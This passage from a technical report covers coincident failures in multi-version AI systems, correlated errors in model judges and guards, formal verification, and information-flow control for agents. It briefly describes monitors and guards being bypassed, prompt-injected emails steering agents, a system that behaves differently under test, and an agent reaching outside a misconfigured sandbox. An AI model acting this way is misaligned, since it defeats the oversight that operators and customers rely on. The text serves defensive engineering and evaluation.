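Both components in that model come from the same development process, so they find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to components produced in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each process, A and B, now has its own difficulty function, and

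P(both fail) = (average θ of A) × (average θ of B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easier than average for B, the covariance is negative, and the probability that both fail is lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Suppose again that each component fails half the time on 1% of demands and once in 1,000 otherwise, but the hard 1% is different for each. Each still fails once in 167 demands, but they now fail together only once in about 91,000, compared with once in 400 when they shared the same hard demands. An operator therefore cannot tell from the individual failure rates which case applies.

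### From 27 programmers to 48 coding agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately would fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

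The result is often cited as a reason not to use N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs and voting on the output. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. But the same data also gave some support to voting. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though this varied widely, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

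Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 combinations of agent software and model, and each combination wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs and were then tested on a million more. On 429 inputs, two or more of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

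Changing the programming language did not prevent shared failures. Within each of the three languages, the programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with the expected 24, 5 and 3. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that can contain three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

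Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but one program caused more than half of the single-program failures, with 10,469. The other 47 averaged about 173, not far above the voting groups' 131. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program. This is still useful because an operator can't always spot the bad program in advance; one with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

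Because of the shared mistake, the groups of three failed about 400 times as often as they would have if the 48 programs had kept their individual failure rates but failed independently. With independent failures, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million inputs. Choosing a better program would have led to fewer failures than voting in this case, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed on any of the million inputs.

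### Mixing human and model programmers

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) applied the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models to much larger collections of programs. The programs were solutions to three programming-contest problems, some submitted by people before language models were common and thousands more written by 14 models. The study compared the average failure rate of single programs with that of pairs, counting a pair as failed only if both programs failed on the same test.

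To compare programs of similar quality, they discarded the least reliable ones until the average failure rate fell to a chosen level. The table shows how many times rarer failure became when they added a second program. The last column shows the improvement there would be if the programs failed independently, which is 1 divided by the failure rate.

| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
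|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human's program with a model's gave the best result in both rows and in almost every comparison in the study. On the 3n+1 problem, some of these mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which requires the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. A possible reason is that human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, while programs from commercial models failed on those inputs only about 2.5% of the time.

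These multipliers are much larger than those in the two interceptor experiments, but they may not be typical because the problems are small, most of the programs left after filtering are perfect, and Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the results at very low failure rates. The second row shows that a pair can improve reliability several hundredfold and still be far less reliable than it would be if its two programs failed independently.

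*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains on more varied problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems in five languages. A majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary inputs. Voting may therefore help least with unusual inputs, even though those are where operators most want a backup.

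### When models give the same wrong answer

All of these experiments tested programs, written by people or by models, rather than models answering users. A finished program usually gives the same output for the same input, and a precise specification determines whether that output is right. A support assistant produces a new answer each time, to questions that nobody specified in advance, so evidence about coincident failures there has to come from models' answers to users.

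*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

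These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they are not rates of coincident failure. They matter because operators often use disagreement between models as a warning. If two models give different wrong answers, the operator can ask a person to investigate, but if they give the same wrong answer, there is no warning.

A vote among many models can fail for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

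Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. Voting would therefore have been better than choosing a model blindly, but worse than testing the models first and using the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not select the correct answer when most models were wrong.

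### Panels of judges

Shared errors also affect the use of models as oracles. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. This happens because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct when its own answer is the same. An operator who uses such a judge to count failures will therefore miss many of the failures that the judge would also have made.

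A panel of judges from different companies might seem to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for effective sample size from the previous section gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

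so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, where independence predicted less than one. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel as a whole scored 72.0% and the best judge alone 71.8%. On two related sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

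Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, because the answer counted as correct for each question was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the questions came from those on which people disagreed most. But Kohli found a similar effective size, 2.0, on a different task, in which judges picked the better of two replies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also had judges choose between two replies. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three of the strongest models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right far more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence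 would predict. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, so when one was wrong, another was wrong too in roughly 60% of cases.

On a common set of 400 pairs of replies, the panels compared as follows.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 10 | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
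| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number made the best decisions, because its members were individually much better. Ties counted as wrong, which lowered the score of the ten small models. The effective number measures how much the judges' votes repeat one another, so an operator can use it to decide how far to trust their agreement, but not to choose a panel. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three leading models 68.0%, so the ranking of panels can change with the task.

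### Counting failures on the same demands

A second component mainly protects against failures peculiar to the first, and against the risk that the first is unusually bad. To measure this benefit, the operator needs to test each combination by giving both components the same random sample of real demands and having a reliable oracle judge both sets of results. Separate failure rates, however precise, don't show how often both components fail on the same demand.

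Suppose an operator sends 10,000 past conversations to both its assistant and a second model, in fresh sessions, with these results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 9,590 | 210 |
| Assistant wrong | 110 | 90 |

The assistant failed 200 times and the second model 300 times. If the failures were independent, about 200 × 300 ÷ 10,000 = 6 would coincide, according to the formula Nogueira and colleagues use for each pair of programs. The actual number is 90, which is 15 times as many.

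The second model could still be useful if the operator sent a conversation to a person whenever the two answers conflicted. If the models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the 90 coincident failures, 54 wrong answers would go unnoticed instead of 200. Staff would have to review 356 conversations, more than half of which the assistant had handled correctly. In practice, deciding whether two differently worded answers conflict would introduce further errors.

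The important figure is the share of the first component's failures on which the second also fails, here 90 out of 200, or 45%. With 200 independent failures, the margin of error is about seven points either way. To estimate this share, an operator needs to run the second model only on the assistant's known failures, not on all 10,000 conversations. But those failures must have been found without the second model's help. If it had acted as the judge, the sample would have left out the failures it could not recognize, and it would have looked much better than it was. The overall figure can also hide differences between kinds of demand, and clustered demands reduce the effective number of failures, as they do for a single system.

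### Why guards' miss rates do not multiply

A guard has an easier job than a second assistant, because it only has to recognize a bad answer. The probability that a bad answer reaches the customer is

P(model fails) × P(guard misses the failure, given that the model failed)

This formula is always correct, but operators can go wrong by using a miss rate from the guard's own tests as the second term, because those tests may contain obvious failures or failures of some other model. Littlewood and colleagues ask the same question about defensive code in ordinary programs, which is how likely the code is to fail when a failure it is supposed to catch occurs.

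Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers in a million conversations, 200 of them because its document store still contains a withdrawn refund policy. The operator adds a guard, a model that checks answers against the same document store. The guard missed 10% of failures in testing, so the operator expects 100 wrong answers to get through. But it approves all 200 of the outdated answers because they match the document store, and it misses 10% of the other 800, so 280 get through.

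If the operator adds a second model that uses the same documents, it would again approve the 200 outdated answers and catch most of the other failures. The operator could instead add a crude check that compares any deadline in the reply with the company's order system. Suppose this check misses 5% of the outdated answers and half of all other failures, and that its misses are otherwise unrelated to the first guard's.

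| Second guard | Failures it would miss alone | Failures that get past both guards |
|---|---|---|
| Another model using the same documents | 280 | 208 |
| Check against the order system | 410 | 50 |

Multiplying the 10% miss rates of two model guards would give a prediction of only 10 failures. Although the check against the order system is less effective by itself, it is by far the more useful addition because it has different weaknesses. Adding a third model that reads the same documents would barely lower the number of failures below 208.

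Guards can share a source of error with the model in less obvious ways, as Anthropic's monitors did when they relied on the model's own mistaken reasoning. Also, how often the model and the guard fail together in ordinary use does not predict how often attackers will find an input that gets past both.

Adding a guard also does little to reduce the evidence needed for a very strong claim. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million ends in an uncaught failure, an operator could observe 3 million independent conversations without one. If the assistant is known to fail once in 1,000 conversations, the operator could instead show that the guard misses fewer than one failure in 1,000. That would require about 3,000 independent failures, all caught, and the assistant would need about 3 million conversations to produce them. The operator could save most of that time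 by writing the failures itself, but would then have to show that they are as hard to catch as real ones. It could also support such a claim by using a guard simple enough to verify, such as one that blocks every refund above a fixed amount.

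## Which properties need proof, and what can be proved?

Field data can show that a failure is rare, but some requirements allow no failures. An operator may have to promise that its assistant never sends a payment without approval, or that no attacker can get another customer's address out of it. Even a billion conversations without such a failure don't guarantee that the next one will be free of it, particularly if an attacker picks an input that nobody has tried. An operator may also need to know that a secret has no influence on what the assistant writes. Reading the whole log might not reveal a violation, because the secret could leak through text that looks normal.

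Formal verification means proving mathematically that a description of a system meets a stated specification for every input the proof covers. A single proof can therefore cover inputs that have never occurred. But the proof applies only to the description, so somebody still has to check that the description matches the real system.

### Leaks that leave no trace in a log

Suppose a customer's account has a fraud flag that the support assistant can read but must not disclose. The customer asks how long a refund will take, and the assistant answers "ten working days". The reply doesn't mention fraud, but if the assistant would have answered "three" without the flag, a customer who knows the usual answer can work out that something is wrong with the account. The log records only the reply the assistant gave, so it can't show whether the flag changed that reply.

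The property that rules out such leaks is called noninterference, a term Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system has it if any two runs with the same public inputs give the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. The definition compares pairs of runs, so a single run cannot prove noninterference and usually cannot disprove it.

For a language model, which samples its replies, the two runs must give the same probability distribution of outputs. Suppose the assistant offers to call back 30% of flagged customers and 10% of others. Either reply is possible with or without the flag, but a flagged customer who asks in three fresh sessions is 27 times as likely to get three offers as an unflagged one, so getting three offers is evidence of the flag.

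An operator can search for leaks by replaying conversations with the flag switched and comparing the replies. A clear difference shows a leak. Even if the replies to 1,000 questions match, an attacker may find another question for which they differ.

Confidentiality and integrity both have this form. *SPA* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, takes its definitions from two classic security models. In Bell and LaPadula's model, sensitive data must not flow to anyone who isn't authorized to receive them. In Biba's, untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted inputs. For integrity, the attacker's text takes the place of the secret, so two runs that differ only in the wording of an incoming email should lead to the same payments. Field data can be used to count the breaches that somebody recognized, such as an invoice query answered with a stranger's address,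 but not to establish that no influence exists.

The easiest way to prove noninterference is to withhold the secret. If the fraud flag never enters the input, and nothing else in the input depends on it, no model's reply can depend on it, however large the model is.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

Some claims are about the model's own behavior, and proving them requires reasoning about the model's weights. A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output satisfies the condition for every input in the set.

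Take a tiny network with one input, *x*, which can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two internal units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = 3 − 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

The aim is to prove that *y* is always positive. Each internal unit lies between 0 and 1. If the verifier uses only those ranges, its lower bound on *y* is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units can never both equal 1.

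The verifier can then split the inputs into two cases. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at least 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is at least 1. Together, the cases prove the claim for infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

In the worst case, each additional unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so 30 such units could require over a billion checks. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds to avoid most of this case splitting, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

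An annual competition shows what these tools are expected to do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 results list 13 tools. The next table gives some of the 2026 problems, from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

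| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable within a given region |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A system that starts in a safe state stays in one |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in range, or moves the right way, when sensor readings change |
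| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each color value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

Research teams proposed these problems, and the tools did not solve all of them. In the main track, the winning tool proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. In a separate test on six image classifiers, the same tool left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

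Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2026, the organizers tightened their rules because the old allowance for rounding could, in principle, let two contradictory answers both count as correct.

### From image classifiers to language models

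The vision transformers in the table have the same basic architecture as language models, but their designers had to cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary open-weight language model, has about 920,000 times as many parameters as the larger of them.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt at proof on a real language model so far. It tests whether the most likely next token (piece of text) from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. The method certified this for 98%, 92% and 40% of 50 prompts at three increasing sizes of change.

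The two larger changes were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, by the paper's calibration, so the certificates don't cover any other prompt that a user could type. The result is impressive for a network of this size, but it is closer to a careful estimate than to a proof because the certificates rely partly on sampling. The researchers estimated one bound from 20 random changes and doubled it for safety. When they had multiplied it by 1.5 instead, two certificates turned out to be false.

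Other researchers simplify the model or the question. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one mechanism in GPT-2 with a small program and proved how the program behaves on 1,280 prompts, but the proof doesn't apply to the original GPT-2. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) worked on guarantees that a text model's output stays the same when words are replaced with substitutes. This is useful for a spam filter, but it doesn't establish that the original output was right.

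*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification from the weights is fundamentally incompatible with modern language models because it doesn't scale, its bounds become too loose, and outsiders can't see the weights of the leading models. Better methods could reduce the first two difficulties, and a developer can always examine its own models' weights. But even a verifier that could handle any network would need a specified property to prove.

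### "Harmless" has no formal definition

For an aircraft controller, engineers can write down the states the aircraft must avoid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks how anyone would do the same for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world and on what the user does next. "Charge it overnight" is good advice for most phones but dangerous for one with a swollen battery. People also disagree about borderline cases, as the clinicians who rated OpenAI's mental-health replies did.

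One alternative is to require that the assistant never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read such beliefs from a network. Another is to prove a simpler property that usually accompanies harmlessness. For example, an operator could ban any sentence that tells a customer to charge a damaged battery. An assistant trained to satisfy that rule might write "leave it plugged in until morning" instead. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people or systems optimize for it.

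"Helpful" is no easier to specify, but a proof of harmlessness is of little use unless the specification also requires some useful work. A system that refuses every request can satisfy almost any list of forbidden outputs.

### Certificates for a stated set of prompts

Developers can avoid the definition problem by choosing an oracle, such as a particular toxicity classifier, and defining failure by its output. They can then put firm bounds on how often a model fails by that definition.

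Sampling can bound the probability that a model fails on a single prompt. If 1,000 independent replies contain no failures, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval puts the failure probability between 0% and 0.53%, with 99% confidence. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) that the lower end stays at zero until a failure appears, even if the model can fail. Their method searches for harmful replies and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total is a guaranteed lower bound, so it can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

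*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound as well as a lower one. The method builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 55%, the unacceptable ones 30%, and the unfinished ones 15%. The chance of an unacceptable reply to this prompt must then be between 30% and 45%. This range is certain and needs no confidence level, because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities.

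Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke bad behavior. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable reply was more than 10%, and used a Clopper–Pearson interval to estimate the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. They tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

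| Task | Share of prompts certified risky, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Revealing a private email address | At least 42% for every model |
| Writing insecure code | At least 27% for every model, and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Writing toxic text | At least 14% and 26% for two Qwen3 models, and 83% to 90% for the other three |

These are minimum figures, because prompts that BEAVER could not classify count as not risky. They are strong evidence that it was easy to get unacceptable replies from the models, but much weaker evidence of safety, since a "safe" prompt could still produce an unacceptable reply 10% of the time.

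The certificates also have a narrow scope. Replies were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and the computation needed rises steeply with length. The privacy prompts came from only 50 base requests, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of request. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which customers of a commercial service may not get. An operator would also have to show that the prompts resemble its own traffic, just as it would for a benchmark.

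Testing many versions of a system and keeping one that passes also raises the chance of certifying an unacceptable version. If each of 20 unacceptable versions has an independent 5% chance of receiving a certificate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get it. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies upper bounds on the risk of unsafe output, divides the allowed error among the versions to limit this risk. With 20 versions and an overall allowance of 5%, each would get 0.25%.

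### What can be proved around the model

Many important failures involve an action the system takes, such as sending data or changing an account, rather than the text it produces. Ordinary software carries out these actions, and engineers can prove properties of that software without understanding the model.

| Mechanism | What a proof can establish | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | The assistant can use only the tools and records on its list | Misuse of a permitted tool |
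| Information-flow control | Data marked secret never reach an unauthorized recipient | Wrong or missing markings |
| Sandbox, an isolated environment for running code | The code can't reach outside files or networks | Wrong settings or faulty hardware |
| Restricted output format | Every finished reply follows the format | Whether the contents are true |
| Differentially private training | No single training record has much influence on the model | Secrets in many records, or in later inputs |
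| Verified code | The program meets its specification on every input | Mistakes in the specification |

A proof about a sandbox applies to the real sandbox only if the two match. In the security tests described earlier, Claude reached real organizations because a misconfiguration had left internet access open. A proof that the intended configuration blocked all outside traffic would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the incidents.

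Software can enforce an output format by giving zero probability to any token that would break it. Every reply that finishes is then valid in format, although one that hits a length limit may be cut off. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found a similar contrast between form and content with statistical certificates. JSON output could be certified without the system declining any requests, but on a set of open-ended factual questions, no configuration could be certified even when the allowed risk was 20%.

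Differential privacy, like noninterference, compares two cases, but it allows a small difference between them. Let *D* and *D*′ be training sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set *S* of possible trained models, the procedure must satisfy

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ

When δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, adding one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee weakens if the same secret appears in several records. With 20 copies, an outcome could become up to e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The guarantee also does not cover a customer file that the assistant retrieves after training.

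### Following data from one tool to another

Access permissions control whether an assistant may read a file or send an email, but not whether it may email what it has read. An assistant allowed to read customer records and email suppliers could send the records to a supplier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends information-flow control in addition to strict permissions. With information-flow control, the software labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data move.

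*SPA* describes FIDES, a system that labels the model's current context for confidentiality and integrity by combining the labels of everything the model has read. FIDES checks each tool call against these two labels. If the assistant reads an email from a stranger, its context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any tool that requires trusted input, whether or not the model recognized the email as an attack.

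The software also blocks legitimate work. For example, the assistant may need to send a parcel to an address in a customer's email. The model mixes everything in its context, so the software can't easily trace which parts influenced a reply. One remedy, described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), is to divide the work between one model that has tools but never sees untrusted data and another that reads untrusted data but has no tools. The paper proposes a more flexible system, in which the second model can keep some tools as long as its labels permit each call.

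Labels on data can still miss a leak through the choice of action. Suppose a program sends one standard email to customers with a fraud flag and another to everyone else. Neither text contains the flag, so both could carry a "public" label, but the choice between them reveals it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's guarantee doesn't account for this kind of dependence. The paper proves a form of noninterference for every agent written in its own small language. The theorem allows for random model outputs but doesn't cover leaks through whether a program finishes.

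All these proofs assume that somebody has supplied correct labels. *RTBAS* (2025), another labelling system, makes the same assumption and also assumes that each tool follows the same rules internally. If a note-taking tool stores a customer's address in a file that a second tool publishes, the address can leak even though the assistant made no forbidden call.

### A payment that needs approval

Suppose a company wants its assistant to prepare payments but never send one by itself. The specification could be that every payment must match an authorized employee's approval for the same account and amount, and that each approval can be used for only one payment.

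The assistant has no bank credentials and can only add proposals to a queue. An employee approves them through a separate login. A small payment program holds the credentials. When it runs, it looks for a matching unused approval, marks it as used and sends the payment, all as one indivisible step.

At the start there are no payments, so the specification holds. Only three kinds of event can follow:

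1. The assistant writes a proposal. This changes no payments or approvals, so the specification still holds.
2. An employee approves a proposal. This adds an unused approval, and every earlier payment keeps its own.
3. The payment program runs. It either finds a matching unused approval and uses it up, or sends nothing.

No event can break the specification, so it always holds. The proof assumes nothing about what the assistant writes, so it covers every prompt, every attack on the model and any model that replaces it. It does assume that the third event is indivisible, because if two copies of the program could read the same approval before either marked it as used, the company might pay twice.

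The operator could instead have written "never pay without approval" in the assistant's instructions, but then an attacker would only have to persuade the model to ignore it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes the same argument about privacy rules and puts them in code that the agent can't influence. The confirmation step missing from Meta's account-recovery interface would have been a rule of the same kind.

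The proof does not cover any other route to the bank, such as an old script with its own password. It also does not cover the employee's judgement. If the assistant describes an attacker's account as the landlord's and the employee approves the payment, the attacker gets the money even though the specification holds. The company can measure this risk by adding false proposals to the queue and counting how many its employees approve.

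### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning from payments to the physical world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish that a violation is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability.

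They begin with the weaknesses of testing. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may always be better than the testers at finding bad inputs. A system could also recognize a test and behave differently in it, in which case more testing of the same kind would not help. Other industries have moved from experience to theory with good results. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

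The proposal also addresses the problem of network size. The verifier can check each plan or program that the network produces, so it doesn't have to analyze the network itself. The AI can be as large and opaque as its developers like, provided that no output is acted on before it passes the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a proof can allow for errors in the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model will stay safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is one in 1,000 and the plan has 100 steps, that is about 90%. But somebody has to justify the value of ε. To keep the risk from model error below one in a million over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a billion, and observation can't easily support such a figure, for the reasons given earlier.

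Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. If the range for a support assistant included everything a customer might do with a piece of advice, very little advice could be proved safe.

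The other main objection is that the specification may be incomplete, for the same reasons that "harmful" is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing a complete specification gets harder as systems become more general. Their most convincing near-term examples, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, have narrow specifications. The approach looks practical for systems like these but remains a research program for a general assistant.

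### Checking each action as it happens

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a guard to check a learned component's behavior in the circumstances that actually arise, rather than proving in advance that the component behaves well in all circumstances. Engineers call such checking runtime verification. The proof then has to cover only the guard and its response when a check fails.

What can be proved depends on whether the guard itself needs AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a guard that doesn't, for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. The guard is a conventional navigation system, which can check the drone's position and take over if it strays, whatever the AI was trying to do. The payment program is also a guard that doesn't need AI.

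A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard needs the positions of other road users. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 detected her more than five seconds before impact, but its software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's actions against the same picture of the road would have made the same error. The wrong-world-model objection therefore applies to guards too, including those that must decide whether advice is harmful. That decision usually requires a second language model, which may fail on the same conversations as the first.

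They propose using several layers, as nuclear plants do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a simple, thoroughly verified shutdown system is the last resort. A support assistant could have a second model that screens its advice, plus a fixed rule that sends every conversation containing the words "swollen battery" to a person. The rule is crude and would miss a customer who wrote "puffy", but engineers can prove exactly what it does. The screening model makes it less likely that safety will depend on the rule.

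Designers can also change the task to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own track so it doesn't need to recognize pedestrians. Similarly, an assistant could insert refund deadlines from a table instead of generating them.

A verified guard also makes field data more informative, because the proof gives an assessor grounds for the kind of prior confidence described earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure support an expectation of about 10*n* more failure-free hours.

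### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialized labor, and they expected AI to take over much of it. AI systems now write long proofs. Users don't have to understand these proofs or trust whatever wrote them, because a program of a few hundred lines can check each step. Companies may therefore be able to afford proofs for ordinary components such as payment programs and permission systems, and not only for aircraft.

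Developers are also using AI to write verification tools. Vibecheck, which was built largely by prompting AI, came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track to the winner's 3,164. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for it. Still, the competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof when they report that a property holds, so users have to trust the tool's code. The organizers want to introduce that requirement in the long term.

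The weak point moves to the translation of the real system into mathematics. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) used GPT-4o to write scripts that formally described pieces of blockchain software, then checked the scripts with a conventional solver. The detection rate was 91.6%, but it fell to 66.3% without a step that repaired faulty scripts. Many of the unrepaired scripts didn't run, which an engineer would notice. A script that runs but describes a slightly different program is more dangerous, because the solver will give a correct answer about the wrong program.

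A specification can also be incomplete. Suppose somebody writes that every payment must match an approval but forgets to add that each approval can be used only once. An AI could write a program that pays the same invoice 100 times on one approval, along with a valid proof that the program meets the specification. The checker would accept the proof, and only a person who knew how the company is supposed to pay its bills would notice the missing rule.

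## What would justify certifying a system that keeps changing?

When a company replaces the language model in its payment service, a failure rate measured on the old model may no longer hold, although a proof that the payment program never pays without approval remains valid. Providers often replace or adjust hosted models, so anyone who certifies such a service has to state which system the certificate covers and how long it lasts.

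A useful certificate asserts five things:

- a configuration, which for a support assistant includes the model version, instructions, documents, filters, permissions and routing
- a use, such as billing disputes from a stated group of customers
- a level of risk, such as serious failures in fewer than 2.5% of conversations
- a level of confidence, such as 95%
- a period of validity, with a list of changes that would end it early

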